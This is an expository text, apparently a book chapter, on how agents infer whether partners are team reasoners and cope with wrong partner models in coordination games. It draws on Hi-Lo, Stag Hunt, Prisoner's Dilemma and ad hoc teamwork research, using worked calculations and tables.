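Suppose an agent playing Hi-Lo with payoffs of 2 and 1 thinks its partner has a 0.3 probability of being a team reasoner. Suppose also that outsiders choose Hi one time in three. Choosing Hi is then the best protocol for team reasoners at any positive ω, so they always choose it. That makes them three times as likely as outsiders to choose Hi, so each Hi choice triples the odds that the partner is a team reasoner. The odds start at 3 to 7 and rise to 9 to 7, 27 to 7 and 81 to 7 after one, two and three Hi choices. These are probabilities of about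 0.56, 0.79 and 0.92.

A single Lo would reduce the belief to zero permanently, because these team reasoners never choose Lo. A designer can keep the belief above zero by assuming that team reasoners slip 5 per cent of the time. Three Hi choices then raise the belief to 0.91, and a Lo after that lowers it to 0.43. The partner may also come to see the game differently, as players do in Smerilli's model. If there is a one-in-five chance after each round that she frames the game afresh, with the original 0.3 probability of team reasoning, the agent should enter the fourth round with a belief of 0.75 instead of 0.92.

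This learning does not change what the agent should do in this game. Hi does as well as Lo against these outsiders, so the agent can choose Hi whatever it believes. The belief becomes useful when outsiders behave differently or the game changes.

### When team reasoners keep their heads down

If outsiders never choose Hi, a single Hi choice reveals a team reasoner, but the agent may never see a partner choose Hi. At an ω of 0.3, the best protocol for a single round is Lo. Team reasoners and outsiders then behave identically, so the belief stays at 0.3, and two team reasoners can keep earning 1 per round when they could earn 2.

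They can escape by planning for several rounds together. Suppose there are three rounds and the partner knows that the agent is a team reasoner. Choosing Lo throughout is worth 3. Under another plan, both start with Hi and continue only if the partner actually chose Hi. The first round is worth 0.6 and each of the others 1.3, for a total of 3.2.

A plan in which only the partner starts with Hi, while the agent chooses Lo, does even better. The first round then yields nothing if she is a team reasoner and 1 if she is an outsider, an average of 0.7, and the total rises to 3.3. The agent does not need to play Hi as well, because only the partner's way of reasoning is in doubt. HBA would not search for a plan like this, because its beliefs stay fixed while it plans ahead.

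Sometimes Lo is even evidence *for* team reasoning. Suppose outsiders choose Hi a quarter of the time. By Gold and Sugden's calculation, Hi is then the best protocol only if ω is above one third. If ω is 0.3, team reasoners therefore always choose Lo, while outsiders choose it three quarters of the time. If both players choose Lo in the first round, the probability that each is a team reasoner rises from 0.30 to 0.36. This is above the threshold, so Hi is the best protocol for the next round. An agent therefore has to work out the team's plan before it can interpret a partner's choice.

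### Partners who only look like team reasoners

A partner may choose Hi every time without team reasoning. *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) discusses one such player from cognitive hierarchy theory. In this theory, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to a level-0 player, and so on. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player always chooses Hi because it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo. A level-2 player expects to meet level-1 players, so she chooses Hi too.

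Observing more Hi choices cannot distinguish these players from team reasoners, because both always choose Hi. The table shows the effect of allowing for them. The last column splits the prior probability of 0.7 for outsiders into 0.3 for level-1 players and 0.4 for outsiders who choose Hi one time in three.

| Hi choices seen | Belief in a team reasoner, no level-1 players | Belief in a team reasoner, with level-1 players |
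|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Very many | close to 1 | close to 0.50 |

The mistake is harmless in Hi-Lo, since a partner who always chooses Hi is a good partner whatever her reasons. But suppose the players then play a Stag Hunt that Colman and colleagues discuss. Each player gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 8. A level-1 player expects 4.5 from the stag and 7.5 from hares, so she hunts hares.

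If the partner knows that the agent is a team reasoner, and all outsiders hunt hares, the plan to hunt the stag is worth 4 + 5ω to the team. Hunting hares is worth 7, so hunting the stag is better only when ω is above 0.6. After three Hi choices, an agent that has ignored level-1 players puts ω at 0.92 and hunts the stag, expecting an average payoff of 8.6. If ω is 0.49, the plan is worth 6.4, so the agent should hunt hares.

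A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma separates the two much better, because a self-interested individual reasoner defects at every level above 0. Repeating the game weakens this evidence, because an individual reasoner may then cooperate to be rewarded later. HBA, which does not team reason, often cooperated with visitors to the Royal Society exhibition because it predicted that they would reward cooperation. People may do the same. Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, collected people's strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and their beliefs about others' strategies, and classified a substantial fraction of them as level-1 or level-2. The levels in that model apply to whole strategies for the repeated game, so a level-1 player can cooperate just because she expects her partner's strategy to make it worthwhile.

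### A population that tunes ω

Noichl and Marx (2023), in *Simulation of Group Agency*, simulated many agents adjusting ω over time. They placed 100 agents on a grid, where each played only with its direct neighbours, and varied the share of team reasoners and the mix of three games: Hi-Lo, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The remaining "classical" agents never learned. They always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chose at random with equilibrium probabilities in the other two games.

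Each team reasoner set its own ω by adaptive Bayesian optimisation. It tried a value, followed the corresponding plan and recorded its payoff. A statistical model, usually fitted to the last 12 steps, then estimated how the payoff depended on ω, and the agent either tried a new value or kept the one that seemed best. The agent updated its beliefs about payoffs, and did not use its neighbours' choices to infer ω or to learn how they reasoned.

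Noichl and Marx accept that an agent may settle on an inaccurate value of ω that yields high payoffs. Carrying that value over to another game is risky. Their team reasoners cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any ω above about one third, so 0.4 and 0.9 yield the same payoff there and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The difference matters in their version of Hi-Lo, because team reasoners settle on Hi only when ω is above 0.5.

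Team reasoners did well where Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt were common. Classical agents did better as the share of Prisoner's Dilemmas increased, because they could exploit cooperators without risk of being exploited. Adding team reasoners raised the total payoff, and classical agents also gained except when Hi-Lo was the only game.

The team reasoners succeeded in Hi-Lo largely because their competitors were weak. Classical agents who met each other would have done better by always choosing Lo. Noichl and Marx recognised that it was unfair to let only one side learn, so they reran the simulation with individual reasoners who learned a value of ω in the same way. The team reasoners lost their advantage against these agents, who made the same choices as they did in Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt but still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

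The new individual reasoners also only look like team reasoners. Their choices could reveal them in just one of the three games, and in that game they gained by choosing differently. Still, a larger share of team reasoners raised the average payoff for everyone as long as the mixture included some Prisoner's Dilemmas. Noichl and Marx conclude that whether team reasoning survives in an evolving population would depend on how selection works. It would probably lose if agents had to earn more than their neighbours, but it could spread if they only had to reach a certain payoff.

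### Does one round of Hi-Lo teach nothing?

Noichl and Marx justify tuning ω to payoffs partly by arguing that an agent can learn nothing about its partner from the payoff in a single Hi-Lo game, because a classical agent choosing at random could have produced any of the possible payoffs.

This does not follow, because an outcome that is possible under two hypotheses can still be much more likely under one of them. A payoff in Hi-Lo also reveals the partner's choice. An agent that chose Hi gets 2 if its partner chose Hi and nothing otherwise. In the example at the start of this section, that one observation moves the belief from 0.3 to 0.56.

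The claim does hold in one case that can arise in their simulation. Their team reasoners choose at random in Hi-Lo while ω is below 0.5. If they all have such low values, and choose Hi as often as classical agents do, a Hi choice carries no information. But if half of them have passed 0.5 and always choose Hi, while the other half choose it a third of the time, team reasoners choose Hi two thirds of the time on average, twice as often as classical agents. One Hi choice then raises the belief from 0.3 to 0.46.

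The agents in the simulation do not know which neighbour they have just played, so they could not use this evidence to identify a particular team reasoner. They could still use it to estimate how common team reasoners are among their neighbours.

In another simulation, *Choosing to Cooperate* (2020), groups of 100 agents repeatedly choose whether to contribute to a common pot, which the program triples and divides equally. Each agent has a probability of contributing, which starts at 1 for team reasoners and 0 for individualists. After each round, every agent moves its probability part of the way towards the share of the others who contributed. Groups with a majority of team reasoners mostly kept cooperating, while team reasoners in a minority soon learned to stop. Those who were slow to adapt lost noticeably more to the individualists.

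This averaging rule estimates the p that Player 1 lacked, which is how often a partner chooses Hi. It does not estimate ω, but its results can look much like those of Bayes' rule. If an agent in Hi-Lo starts at 0.3 and moves halfway towards each observation, three Hi choices take it to 0.65, 0.83 and 0.91. Against an outsider who chooses Hi one time in three, though, the average hovers around one third however long the game lasts, while the Bayesian belief in a team reasoner falls to zero. Against a level-1 player, the average approaches 1.

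### Inferring a joint plan from movement

One choice between Hi and Lo gives little evidence about a partner, but people usually cooperate through a series of actions, each of which can add some. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that infers from such evidence whether another player is planning cooperatively or competitively.

They tested it on games in which two players move coloured circles around a grid. Each player gets 10 points for reaching a square of her own colour and loses 1 for every attempted move. The round ends as soon as either player reaches her goal, so both can score only if they arrive on the same turn. If they try to enter the same square, who gets in is random. No single move counts as "cooperate" or "defect", so cooperation in the model has to be defined by the kind of planning that produces a move.

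In its cooperative mode, a player imagines a single agent that controls both circles and wants to maximise a weighted sum of the two players' points. She works out what that agent would do and carries out her part. This is team reasoning in all but name, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite Sugden for the idea. In the competitive mode, a player pursues her own points and best responds to an opponent who heads for the goal as if nobody else were there.

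After each round, the model uses Bayes' rule to compare how likely the other player's moves were under cooperative and competitive planning. For example, suppose the other player waits one step from her goal so that both players can arrive together. A cooperative planner has reason to wait, but a competitive one would normally take the last step and collect the points. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that joint success in a coordination game is weak evidence of cooperative intent, because it may be luck. In a social dilemma, only cooperative planning is consistent with both players reaching their goals.

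About 50 pairs of people recruited online played 30 rounds together in each of four games, two coordination games and two social dilemmas. The researchers gave the model each pair's earlier rounds and had it predict whether both players would reach their goals in the next one. They compared its predictions with how often each pair succeeded, and did the same for two simpler versions of the model, each with only one mode. The table gives the correlations.

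| Game | Both modes | Competitive mode only | Cooperative mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordination game | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Second coordination game | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| First dilemma | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Second dilemma | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The second mode adds little in one of the coordination games and a great deal in the dilemmas, as one would expect if coordination reveals less about intentions. The correlations of 0.97 are less impressive than they look because the model had already seen what each pair did. A simple rule that pairs carry on as before might also have predicted well, but the researchers did not report a comparison with one.

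The model also breaks ties, which the team-reasoning schema leaves unresolved. In one game, the players can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, and the two plans are equally good. The model adds value to whatever the pair did together before, so the pair tends to repeat a plan that succeeded by luck. In another game, one player has to go around the other and ends up with 7 points to the other's 9. The model infers from earlier rounds how much weight the pair gives to each player, so the one who gave way last time will probably do so again. Two separately trained agents could use the first method to choose among the nine ordinary levers if they play more than once.

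Unlike circumspect team reasoning, however, the model uses the probability that the partner is cooperating only after forming a cooperative plan, to decide whether to follow it. The plan itself assumes that both players will follow it. The neighbours clearing snow would therefore choose between a plan for four reliable people and no joint plan, although the best plan might allow for absences.

Shum's *Cooperate to Compete* extends this kind of model to contests between teams. An agent can treat its teammates as equals and plan jointly with them, or treat them as less sophisticated players and respond to what it expects them to do, as it does with opponents. Recent agents with Bayesian partner models often make a narrower inference. For instance, the 2026 agent that tracks which skill its teammate is using can infer what the teammate is doing without determining whether the teammate is following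 a joint plan.

### How common is team reasoning among people?

An agent that meets a person for the first time needs a starting value for ω. It is tempting to take this from experiments by counting how many people choose the option that is best for the team. But if c is the proportion who choose it, that figure combines two groups:

c = ωt + (1 − ω)h

Here t is the probability that a team reasoner chooses the option, and h is the probability that an outsider does. In Bardsley's Hi-Lo games, 96 per cent of the students chose Hi. If team reasoners always choose Hi and outsiders do so one time in three, a rate of 96 per cent implies ω is 0.94. If outsiders choose Hi 90 per cent of the time, ω is 0.6. If nearly all outsiders are level-1 players, ω could be zero.

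Experimenters have therefore looked for games in which the rival theories lead to different choices. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, used one in which two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount; otherwise, each loses the larger number. Team reasoners should choose 10. Someone who expects her partner to choose at random should choose 2 or 3, because she would then lose 5.2 on average, compared with 8 if she chose 10.

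The same people played this game with a partner who chose freely and with one whose number a computer picked at random. Bardsley and Ule conclude that team reasoning was the most common behaviour and that best responding to random play does not explain the results. Making the task harder produced only a few choices that looked like responses to random play. The results are good evidence against level-1 reasoning as the main explanation of coordination, though some of the variation between players remained unexplained.

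Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, tested team reasoning against Nash equilibrium. In each of five games, 81 players chose between three options. If both players chose option C, each got more than at the game's only equilibrium, where both choose E. Between 53 and 86 per cent chose C, depending on the game.

These games do not all distinguish team reasoning from level-1 reasoning, as one can check by averaging the payoffs in each row:

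| Game | Chose C, the team's option | What a level-1 player would choose | Chose the level-1 option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | D | 32% |
| 2 | 57% | E | 40% |
| 3 | 56% | C or D | 95% (C and D together) |
| 4 | 86% | C | 86% |
| 5 | 54% | E | 46% |

The highest figure, 86 per cent, comes from the game where a level-1 player also chooses C. In the three games where she clearly would not, the figure is between 53 and 57 per cent. This supports a published comment on the study, *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, which argues that the players were probably a mixture of team reasoners and people who reason at one of the levels. Hardly anyone chose D in games 2 and 5, where neither team reasoning nor level-1 or level-2 reasoning leads to it.

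Games 1, 2 and 5 are also useful because when a team reasoner chooses C and meets a level-1 player, the pair's average payoff is 7, the same as when two level-1 players meet. C is therefore the best protocol for circumspect team reasoners at every positive ω when the outsiders are level-1 players. If all the outsiders were level-1 or level-2 players, ω would be about 0.55.

Some of those who chose C may still have been benefactors, who want what is best for the pair but choose as individuals. More than three quarters of the people who chose C expected their partners to choose it too, and a benefactor with that expectation would also do best by choosing C.

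Framing made a large difference in the other experiment that Colman and colleagues ran with the same 81 people. When they described the payoffs as money raised for a charity or a campaign, 59 and 49 per cent chose the option best for the pair, compared with only 23 and 22 per cent when they described them as winnings from a prize draw or from poker. The published comment objects that this experiment cannot separate team reasoning from a wish to benefit others, because each player decided only how much to give herself and her partner. Whichever motive the players had, an agent should hesitate to use a figure from one setting as its ω in another.

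The later study by Colman and colleagues produced much lower figures. It compared team reasoning with level-1, level-2 and "strong Stackelberg" reasoning, in which a player chooses as if her partner could foresee her choice and would best respond to it. There were 68 players in the main experiment and 59 in the repetition. Across both experiments, the researchers attributed 13 to 20 per cent of choices to team reasoning in games with three options, and 26 to 27 per cent in games with four. Level-1 reasoning accounted for 37 to 50 per cent of choices.

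Each of the four options in the larger games matched exactly one theory. Someone who chose at random would therefore have counted as a team reasoner a quarter of the time, and 26 or 27 per cent is hardly more than that. It is also doubtful that each player had a single way of reasoning, since 79 per cent in the first experiment and 88 per cent in the second reported using more than one in the same game.

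### Friends and strangers

In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) looked for more direct evidence by testing whether people who feel closer to their partner are more likely to choose as team reasoners. The task is like the earlier one with three 10s and a 9. Two players each pick one of six cards and win the number on it only if they pick the same card, and nothing distinguishes cards with the same number. If the cards show 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 1, each player wins 3.3 on average if both pick a 10 and 4.5 if both pick a 9, so team reasoners should pick a 9.

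In an online experiment with 629 people, the researchers tried to strengthen group identity by telling some players what they had in common with their partners and by using words such as "we" and "our". This had no detectable effect on how close people felt or on what they chose. But across all players, those who felt closer to their partners made slightly more team-reasoning choices (a correlation of 0.18).

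The researchers then had 212 people play in a laboratory, either with a friend they had brought or with a stranger. They sorted the players into clusters by their choices in 20 sets of cards. The team-reasoning cluster contained 46 per cent of people playing with strangers but only 21 per cent of people playing with friends. In the online experiment, it contained 40 per cent of players. Thom and colleagues concede that a more elaborate cognitive hierarchy theory might predict the same choices, though it would not obviously explain why those choices are associated with feeling close to a stranger.

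Even if the clusters reflect how people reason, their sizes are poor estimates of ω, because a circumspect team reasoner does not always make the team-reasoning choice. Suppose outsiders always pick one of the highest cards. With five 10s and one 9, the best protocol is to pick the 9 if ω is above 0.36. With three 10s, two 9s and a 1, the best protocol is to pick a 9 only if ω is above 0.85. A team reasoner who correctly put ω at 0.46 would therefore pick the 9 from the first set and a 10 from the second, and the researchers would count her second choice as a failure to team reason.

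The friends behaved more like type-based agents. They felt much closer to their partners than the strangers did, but this closeness did not predict their choices. Their choices depended on whether they thought their friend cared more about matching cards or about winning a lot of points. Thom and colleagues suggest that the friends used what they knew about each other to predict each other's picks. This did not help them match, as friends picked the same card in 4.6 of the 20 sets on average and strangers in 5.2. People's ideas of what their friends cared about also did not correlate positively with what the friends reported.

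## When the assumed partners are wrong

Circumspect team reasoners and HBA choose well only if their models of their partners are roughly right, and at a first meeting they may misjudge their partners, just as those friends did. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the agent's starting information as a list of teammates and their attributes, including possible types, and allows that this list may be incomplete.

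A team reasoner can be wrong about what outsiders do or about ω, and two team reasoners can disagree about ω. Hi-Lo with payoffs of 2 and 1 illustrates how much payoff is lost in each case. The calculations follow from the definitions, and nobody seems to have published them. They assume that the agent is certainly a member of the team and that its partner knows this.

### Wrong about outsiders, or about ω

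Suppose ω is 0.3 and team reasoners assume outsiders choose Hi one time in three. The team reasoners expect about 1.07 from the Hi plan and 0.77 from the Lo plan, so they choose Hi. If outsiders in fact always choose Lo, the Hi plan yields only 0.6 on average, and the Lo plan would have yielded 1.

If team reasoners instead wrongly assume that outsiders always choose Lo, they will choose Lo themselves and get 0.77 when they could have had 1.07. This loss of 0.3 is smaller than the 0.4 they would lose at the same ω by being too optimistic about outsiders. For any ω below one half, the loss from optimism is 1 − 2ω and the loss from pessimism is ω, so optimism leads to the larger loss only when ω is below one third. Above one half, neither mistake matters because Hi is the best plan either way.

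If only one agent learns that outsiders always choose Lo, it can recover only part of the loss. It should switch to Lo, but its team-reasoning partners will still choose Hi, so it earns 0.7. It would earn 1 only if they had learned this too.

Updating ω does not correct a mistaken assumption about how outsiders play. Suppose the agent plays many rounds with an outsider who always chooses Lo, but still assumes that outsiders choose Hi one time in three. Its belief that the partner is a team reasoner soon falls to zero, correctly. But under its assumption about outsiders, Hi and Lo each have an expected payoff of 2/3, so even after a hundred rounds of Lo the agent has no reason to prefer Lo.

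A mistake about ω itself is often harmless. When outsiders always choose Lo, the Hi plan is worth 2ω and the Lo plan is worth 1, so Hi is better whenever ω is above one half. If the team estimates ω at 0.95 and the true value is 0.55, it chooses Hi and loses nothing, because Hi is still the better plan. If it estimates ω at 0.6 and the true value is 0.4, it again chooses Hi but gets 0.2 less than Lo would have given. The loss is large only when the estimate is on the wrong side of one half and the true value is far from one half.

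### When team reasoners disagree

If one team reasoner estimates ω at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, they fail to coordinate in Hi-Lo, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and get nothing. If both used the same estimate, even a bad one, they would earn 1 or 2. Gold and Sugden avoid this problem only by assuming that ω is common knowledge.

They might still disagree even if they knew each other's estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* describe two agents, the first of whom puts the probability of an event at one half and the second at one third. Each knows the other's estimate, but the second does not know that the first knows. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge and can remain different.

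A better remedy is a plan that ignores private estimates. Suppose ω is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, and each team reasoner independently identifies the right value 90 per cent of the time. If they all act on their own estimates, the agent averages about 0.95. It gets 1 if they all choose Lo, and averages 1 if they all choose Hi. Private estimates are worth following only if they are right at least about 94 per cent of the time.

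An estimate of ω can serve as one of the signals in the unreliable team interaction that Pacuit and Roy describe. The team reasoners would still need to share a view of how reliable their estimates are. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Hume thought that people who coordinate must know what behaviour to expect from one another. A plan that everyone follows regardless of her estimate gives them this knowledge.

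HBA does not have this problem in the same form, because it never assumes that its partner shares its prior. However, *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, by Albrecht and two co-authors, cites work in game theory showing that when both players learn about each other but have different priors, they may settle into behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium.

### When a type-based agent's beliefs become correct

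The same article shows that, with the standard Bayesian update, HBA's predictions become arbitrarily accurate if the partner keeps one type throughout, the agent's list includes that type, and the prior gives every listed type some chance. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

An agent can predict its partner's choices accurately without identifying the partner's type. For example, two types might both choose Hi whenever the agent has just chosen Hi. After a Lo, one type has a 10 per cent chance of switching to Lo for good, and the other a 50 per cent chance. An agent that always chooses Hi will predict either type perfectly but never learn which one its partner is.

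The guarantee no longer holds if the partner's type changes, because the product of probabilities can permanently rule out a type that the partner adopts later. Adding the probabilities instead, which is a simpler form of Albrecht's weighted sum, avoids this problem, but the agent may then never become confident of the true type, even if that type is fixed. For example, if the partner always chooses Hi, and the agent compares that type with one that chooses at random, the sum gives the true type a probability of only two thirds, however long they play.

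In the earlier example of learning about a partner, ω started at 0.3 and outsiders chose Hi one time in three. If the agent used the sum there, one Hi would raise its belief that the partner is a team reasoner to 0.56, and more Hi choices would not raise it further. The sum is guaranteed to find the right probabilities only if the types eventually stop choosing the same actions and stop choosing at random. Neither condition holds in the example, because outsiders choose at random and sometimes choose Hi, as team reasoners do.

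With several partners, the agent may also miss a connection between their types. Suppose there are two types, and two partners are each equally often of either type but never of the same type. An agent that keeps separate beliefs about them will give all four combinations a probability of one quarter, including the two that never occur. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, proposed scoring whole combinations of types, which can detect the pattern under the same two conditions as the sum, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of partners. Such connections matter for team reasoning because partners' membership of the team may be correlated.

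### Wrong types that still work

An agent can sometimes complete its task even when its list of possible partner types omits the true one. *Belief and Truth* gives an example in which the agent has to match its partner's action once. The partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent's list has two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict that the partner will go right in the second round, so the agent finishes by then whatever it believes.

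If the agent instead expects right, left, right, left, it will choose the opposite of its partner's action in every round. It will keep failing while always expecting to succeed on the next attempt. The article calls a set of types critical if it can trap the agent in this way. A designer can guard against this by adding a type that learns the partner's behaviour from the partner's actions. Once the learned model is accurate, the agent's beliefs move towards it.

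The article then gives a condition under which wrong types are as good as the true ones. It compares HBA using its list with an ideal version that always knows its partners' types. Suppose the task's states can be grouped so that finished states are grouped only with each other and both versions move between groups with the same probabilities. Then both versions are equally likely to finish within any given time. Computer scientists call this relation a probabilistic bisimulation, and efficient programs can check for it. But the check requires the true types, so a designer can run it for partners she knows but not for strangers. It also covers only whether and when the agent finishes, so it does not distinguish earning 1 from earning 2 in Hi-Lo.

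Many wrong types describe the right kind of behaviour but have the wrong parameter values. In Hi-Lo, the agent may be right that outsiders choose at random but wrong about how often they choose Hi. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes an agent that estimates these values during play. It keeps an estimate for each type and revises some of them after every observation. In level-based foraging, this led to substantially more completed tasks than using random estimates, even when the agent revised the estimate for only one type at each step.

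This would free the agent that was stuck after a hundred rounds of Lo. If it starts by treating every rate of Hi from 0 to 1 as equally likely, ten Lo choices in a row reduce its estimate of that rate to one twelfth, which makes Lo worth 0.92 and Hi 0.17. But while the estimate is still poor, the true type may seem to rule out something that the partner then does, and the agent's belief in that type would fall to zero before the estimate improved. Albrecht and Stone avoid this by replacing zero probabilities with very small ones.

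### Why the starting beliefs matter

In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy tested whether the prior matters when an agent will soon identify its partner. They used a standard set of 78 repeated games, in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. HBA had a list of ten types that always included the true one, and the researchers compared ten ways of setting the prior.

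HBA often identified the partner after three to five rounds, and usually within 20. Yet the choice of prior affected its payoffs thousands of rounds later. Different priors led to different opening moves, to which the partner adapted before HBA had identified the partner's type.

Hi-Lo shows how this can happen. Suppose the partner best responds to how often the agent has chosen Hi so far. If the agent's prior leads it to choose Lo in the first four rounds, the partner will also settle on Lo. By then the agent may know exactly how the partner works, but it would have to play Hi for three rounds, earning nothing, before the partner switched to Hi. Since switching earns more than staying with Lo only over seven or more rounds, an agent with a shorter lookahead stays with Lo and earns 1 per round for the rest of the game.

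Looking further ahead can therefore make the prior matter less. Albrecht and colleagues found that it can also make the prior matter more, because an agent that looks only one step ahead may see no difference between its partner's possible types and so may make the same first move whatever its prior.

Some priors had consistent effects. One gave more weight to partners with whom HBA could get high payoffs, and it raised HBA's own payoffs. Another favoured types that would themselves do well when HBA played its best against them, and it raised the partner's payoffs and the combined total. Neither prior affected which partner HBA actually met. The researchers compare this to optimism, because HBA starts as if it had met a promising partner and quickly corrects itself if it has not. When partners adapt, a designer could have a similar reason to start with ω somewhat higher than the evidence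 supports, though the opening moves would lose more payoff with partners who never adapt. The effects were small. In the examples the researchers plot, payoffs under the different priors differ by at most about 0.2 on the scale from 1 to 4.

### Testing whether a hypothesis is true

Bayesian updating compares the listed types only with each other, so the least bad type can end up with a probability near 1 even if it predicts the partner's choices poorly. The agent needs a different kind of test to detect this. In the Hi-Lo example, an outsider who chooses Hi one time in three would choose Lo twelve times in a row with a probability of about 0.008. An agent that rejects hypotheses at the usual 1 per cent level would give up its assumption about outsiders after the twelfth Lo.

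Partners respond to what has happened, so the agent cannot treat their actions as repeated draws from one distribution. *Belief and Truth* presents a test that allows for this. The agent simulates what a partner of the hypothesised type would have done at each step of the actual history. It scores the real and simulated actions by how well they fit the hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if the difference is larger than chance would explain. It can apply the test to one type or to its whole weighted list of types.

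When partners chose actions from a different random distribution at every step, the test was right nearly all the time with most of the scores tried, even with 20 possible actions. It was less accurate with adaptive partners in the 78 games. It usually kept a correct hypothesis but often failed to reject a wrong one, because a partner may differ from the hypothesis only in situations that never come up. Accuracy improved when the agent chose at random, which brought about more of these situations.

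No test of past actions can help in the ten-round example, because an agent that keeps choosing Lo never learns whether its partner is a copier. The article's version of HBA partly solves this problem because, unlike the version described earlier, it revises its beliefs within each future it considers. It can therefore take into account what the partner's reply to an action would reveal, and would start with Hi in this example. But it can plan only for discoveries about types on its list.

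If the agent rejects every type on its list, it can look for other types or use a *maximin* strategy, which maximizes its lowest possible expected payoff. In Hi-Lo, this means choosing Hi with probability one third, which gives the agent an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever its partner does.

### Types that mix different partners

A type can also mislead an agent that has recognised it correctly. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, show that the reply with the best record against a type can be the worst reply to every member of it. They illustrate this with the results of a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones:

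| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open surgery** | 93% of 87 recovered | 73% of 263 recovered | 78% of 350 recovered |
| **Closed surgery** | 87% of 270 recovered | 69% of 80 recovered | 83% of 350 recovered |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the alternative for both small and large kidney stones, but a lower rate overall because doctors used it mostly on the harder cases. An agent can similarly underrate its best policy if it groups easy and difficult teammates into one type and has mostly tried that policy with the difficult ones.

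The researchers correct for this by weighting each record. A record gets a high weight if the agent used that policy much less often with that teammate than across the whole type. They tested the method in a version of the pursuit game where one of four policies was best for every teammate. When they made the training data favour another policy, four existing methods tended to choose the wrong one, while the corrected agent continued to choose well. Letting the agents watch a teammate for longer raised the other methods' rate of correct choices by about 10 percentage points, but they were still about 40 points behind the corrected agent.

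The correction assumes that the agent knows which teammate each record came from and that nothing else distorts the data. A designer who controls training can avoid the problem more simply by trying every policy with the same mix of teammates. The problem is harder to avoid when the agent learns from records of past interactions, as anyone estimating ω from human behaviour would have to.

### Partners who change

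Even a correct model of a teammate can become wrong during a task. Xing and colleagues mention an agent by Ravula and colleagues that watches for changes in a teammate's pattern of behaviour. An agent can also rely on recent experience without trying to detect the change. *CooT* tests this in Overcooked by suddenly replacing one partner with another that has different habits. Some partners avoid standing still, some prefer it, and some avoid picking up dishes. The agent took 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to do as well as it would have without the switch.

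That is quick for a partner who changes once and then stays the same, but an episode is a whole game, so a partner who keeps changing during a game could change again before the agent adapts. In the Hi-Lo model where partners may see the game afresh after each round, the agent needs beliefs about both ω and how often this happens, and either belief can be wrong.

### Preparing for the worst partner

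A designer can choose a policy that does not depend on finding the right prior. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train an agent while a second process shifts the mix of training partners towards those with whom the agent is doing badly. They measure this either by low payoff or by high *regret*, the difference between the agent's payoff with a partner and the highest payoff it could have got with that partner.

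The two measures lead to different policies. Suppose that a partner in Hi-Lo always chooses Hi or always chooses Lo, and the agent cannot tell which before a single round:

| How the agent chooses | Chance of Hi | Payoff if partner chooses Hi | Payoff if partner chooses Lo | Average if both are equally common | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to an equal mix | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
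| Highest worst-case payoff | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Protecting the worst-case payoff lowers the average payoff by a third, while limiting regret lowers it by a sixth. The second reduction is smaller here because regret reflects the larger potential loss with a partner who chooses Hi.

Regret also helps when some partner ruins every attempt. All policies earn the same with that partner, so an agent that trains for the worst payoff may face only this partner and learn nothing. The regret with such a partner is zero, so training based on regret leaves that partner out. But measuring regret requires estimating the best possible result with every partner, which takes a lot of computation. *ROTATE* (2025) also uses worst-case regret and considers only competent teammates.

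Villin and colleagues compared both methods with a best response to an equal mix of the training partners. They used a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a cooperative cooking task. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the cooking task, each soup is worth 20 points. The new partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma were variations on the training partners, while those in cooking came from a separate training run.

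| | Prisoner's Dilemma, training partners | Prisoner's Dilemma, new partners | Cooking, training partners | Cooking, new partners | Cooking, worst new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to an equal mix | 8.54 | 8.07 | 210 | 151 | 34 |
| Worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 8.34 | 267 | 196 | 66 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 7.96 | 232 | 172 | 65 |

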